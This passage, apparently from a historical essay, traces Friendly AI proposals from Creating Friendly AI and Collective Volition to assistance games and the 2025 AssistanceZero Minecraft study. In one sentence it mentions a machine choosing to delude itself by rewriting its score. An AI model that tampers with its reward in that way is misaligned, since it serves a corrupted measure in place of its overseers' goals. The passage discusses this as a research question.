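Drexler praised *Creating Friendly AI* for beginning to fill one of the greatest gaps in the picture of humanity's future. Within a few years the institute had replaced it with a theory called Collective Volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered this an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words, but he thought it still discounted politics. In June 2006 Yudkowsky announced that his new book chapter was the standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*.

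The institute also later described the problem as harder. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) discusses a paper in which Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, and Anna Salamon warned that specifying human values "may be extraordinarily difficult". The 2001 design was meant to avoid much of that work by letting the AI learn the values, but programmers would still have had to specify what it should learn from and what counts as a mistake.

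Hibbard reconsidered his proposal too. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he lists a September 2012 note on "the error" in his 2001 column. Earlier in 2012 he had argued that a machine whose goal refers to its model of the world won't choose to delude itself, an argument close to Yudkowsky's answer about the rewritten score. That December he became a research associate of the institute he had criticised.

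The idea that a machine should be uncertain about its goal has lasted better than the rest of the design. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it central to his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Researchers now study it in "assistance games", in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at first. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant called AssistanceZero to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. It had to infer from a player's actions which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player wanted. It did better than assistants trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitation, and it significantly reduced the number of actions players needed to finish. Players could remove misplaced blocks when the assistant guessed wrong, but Yudkowsky's AI would have had to guess what was good for everyone, and some of its mistakes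 might have been permanent.
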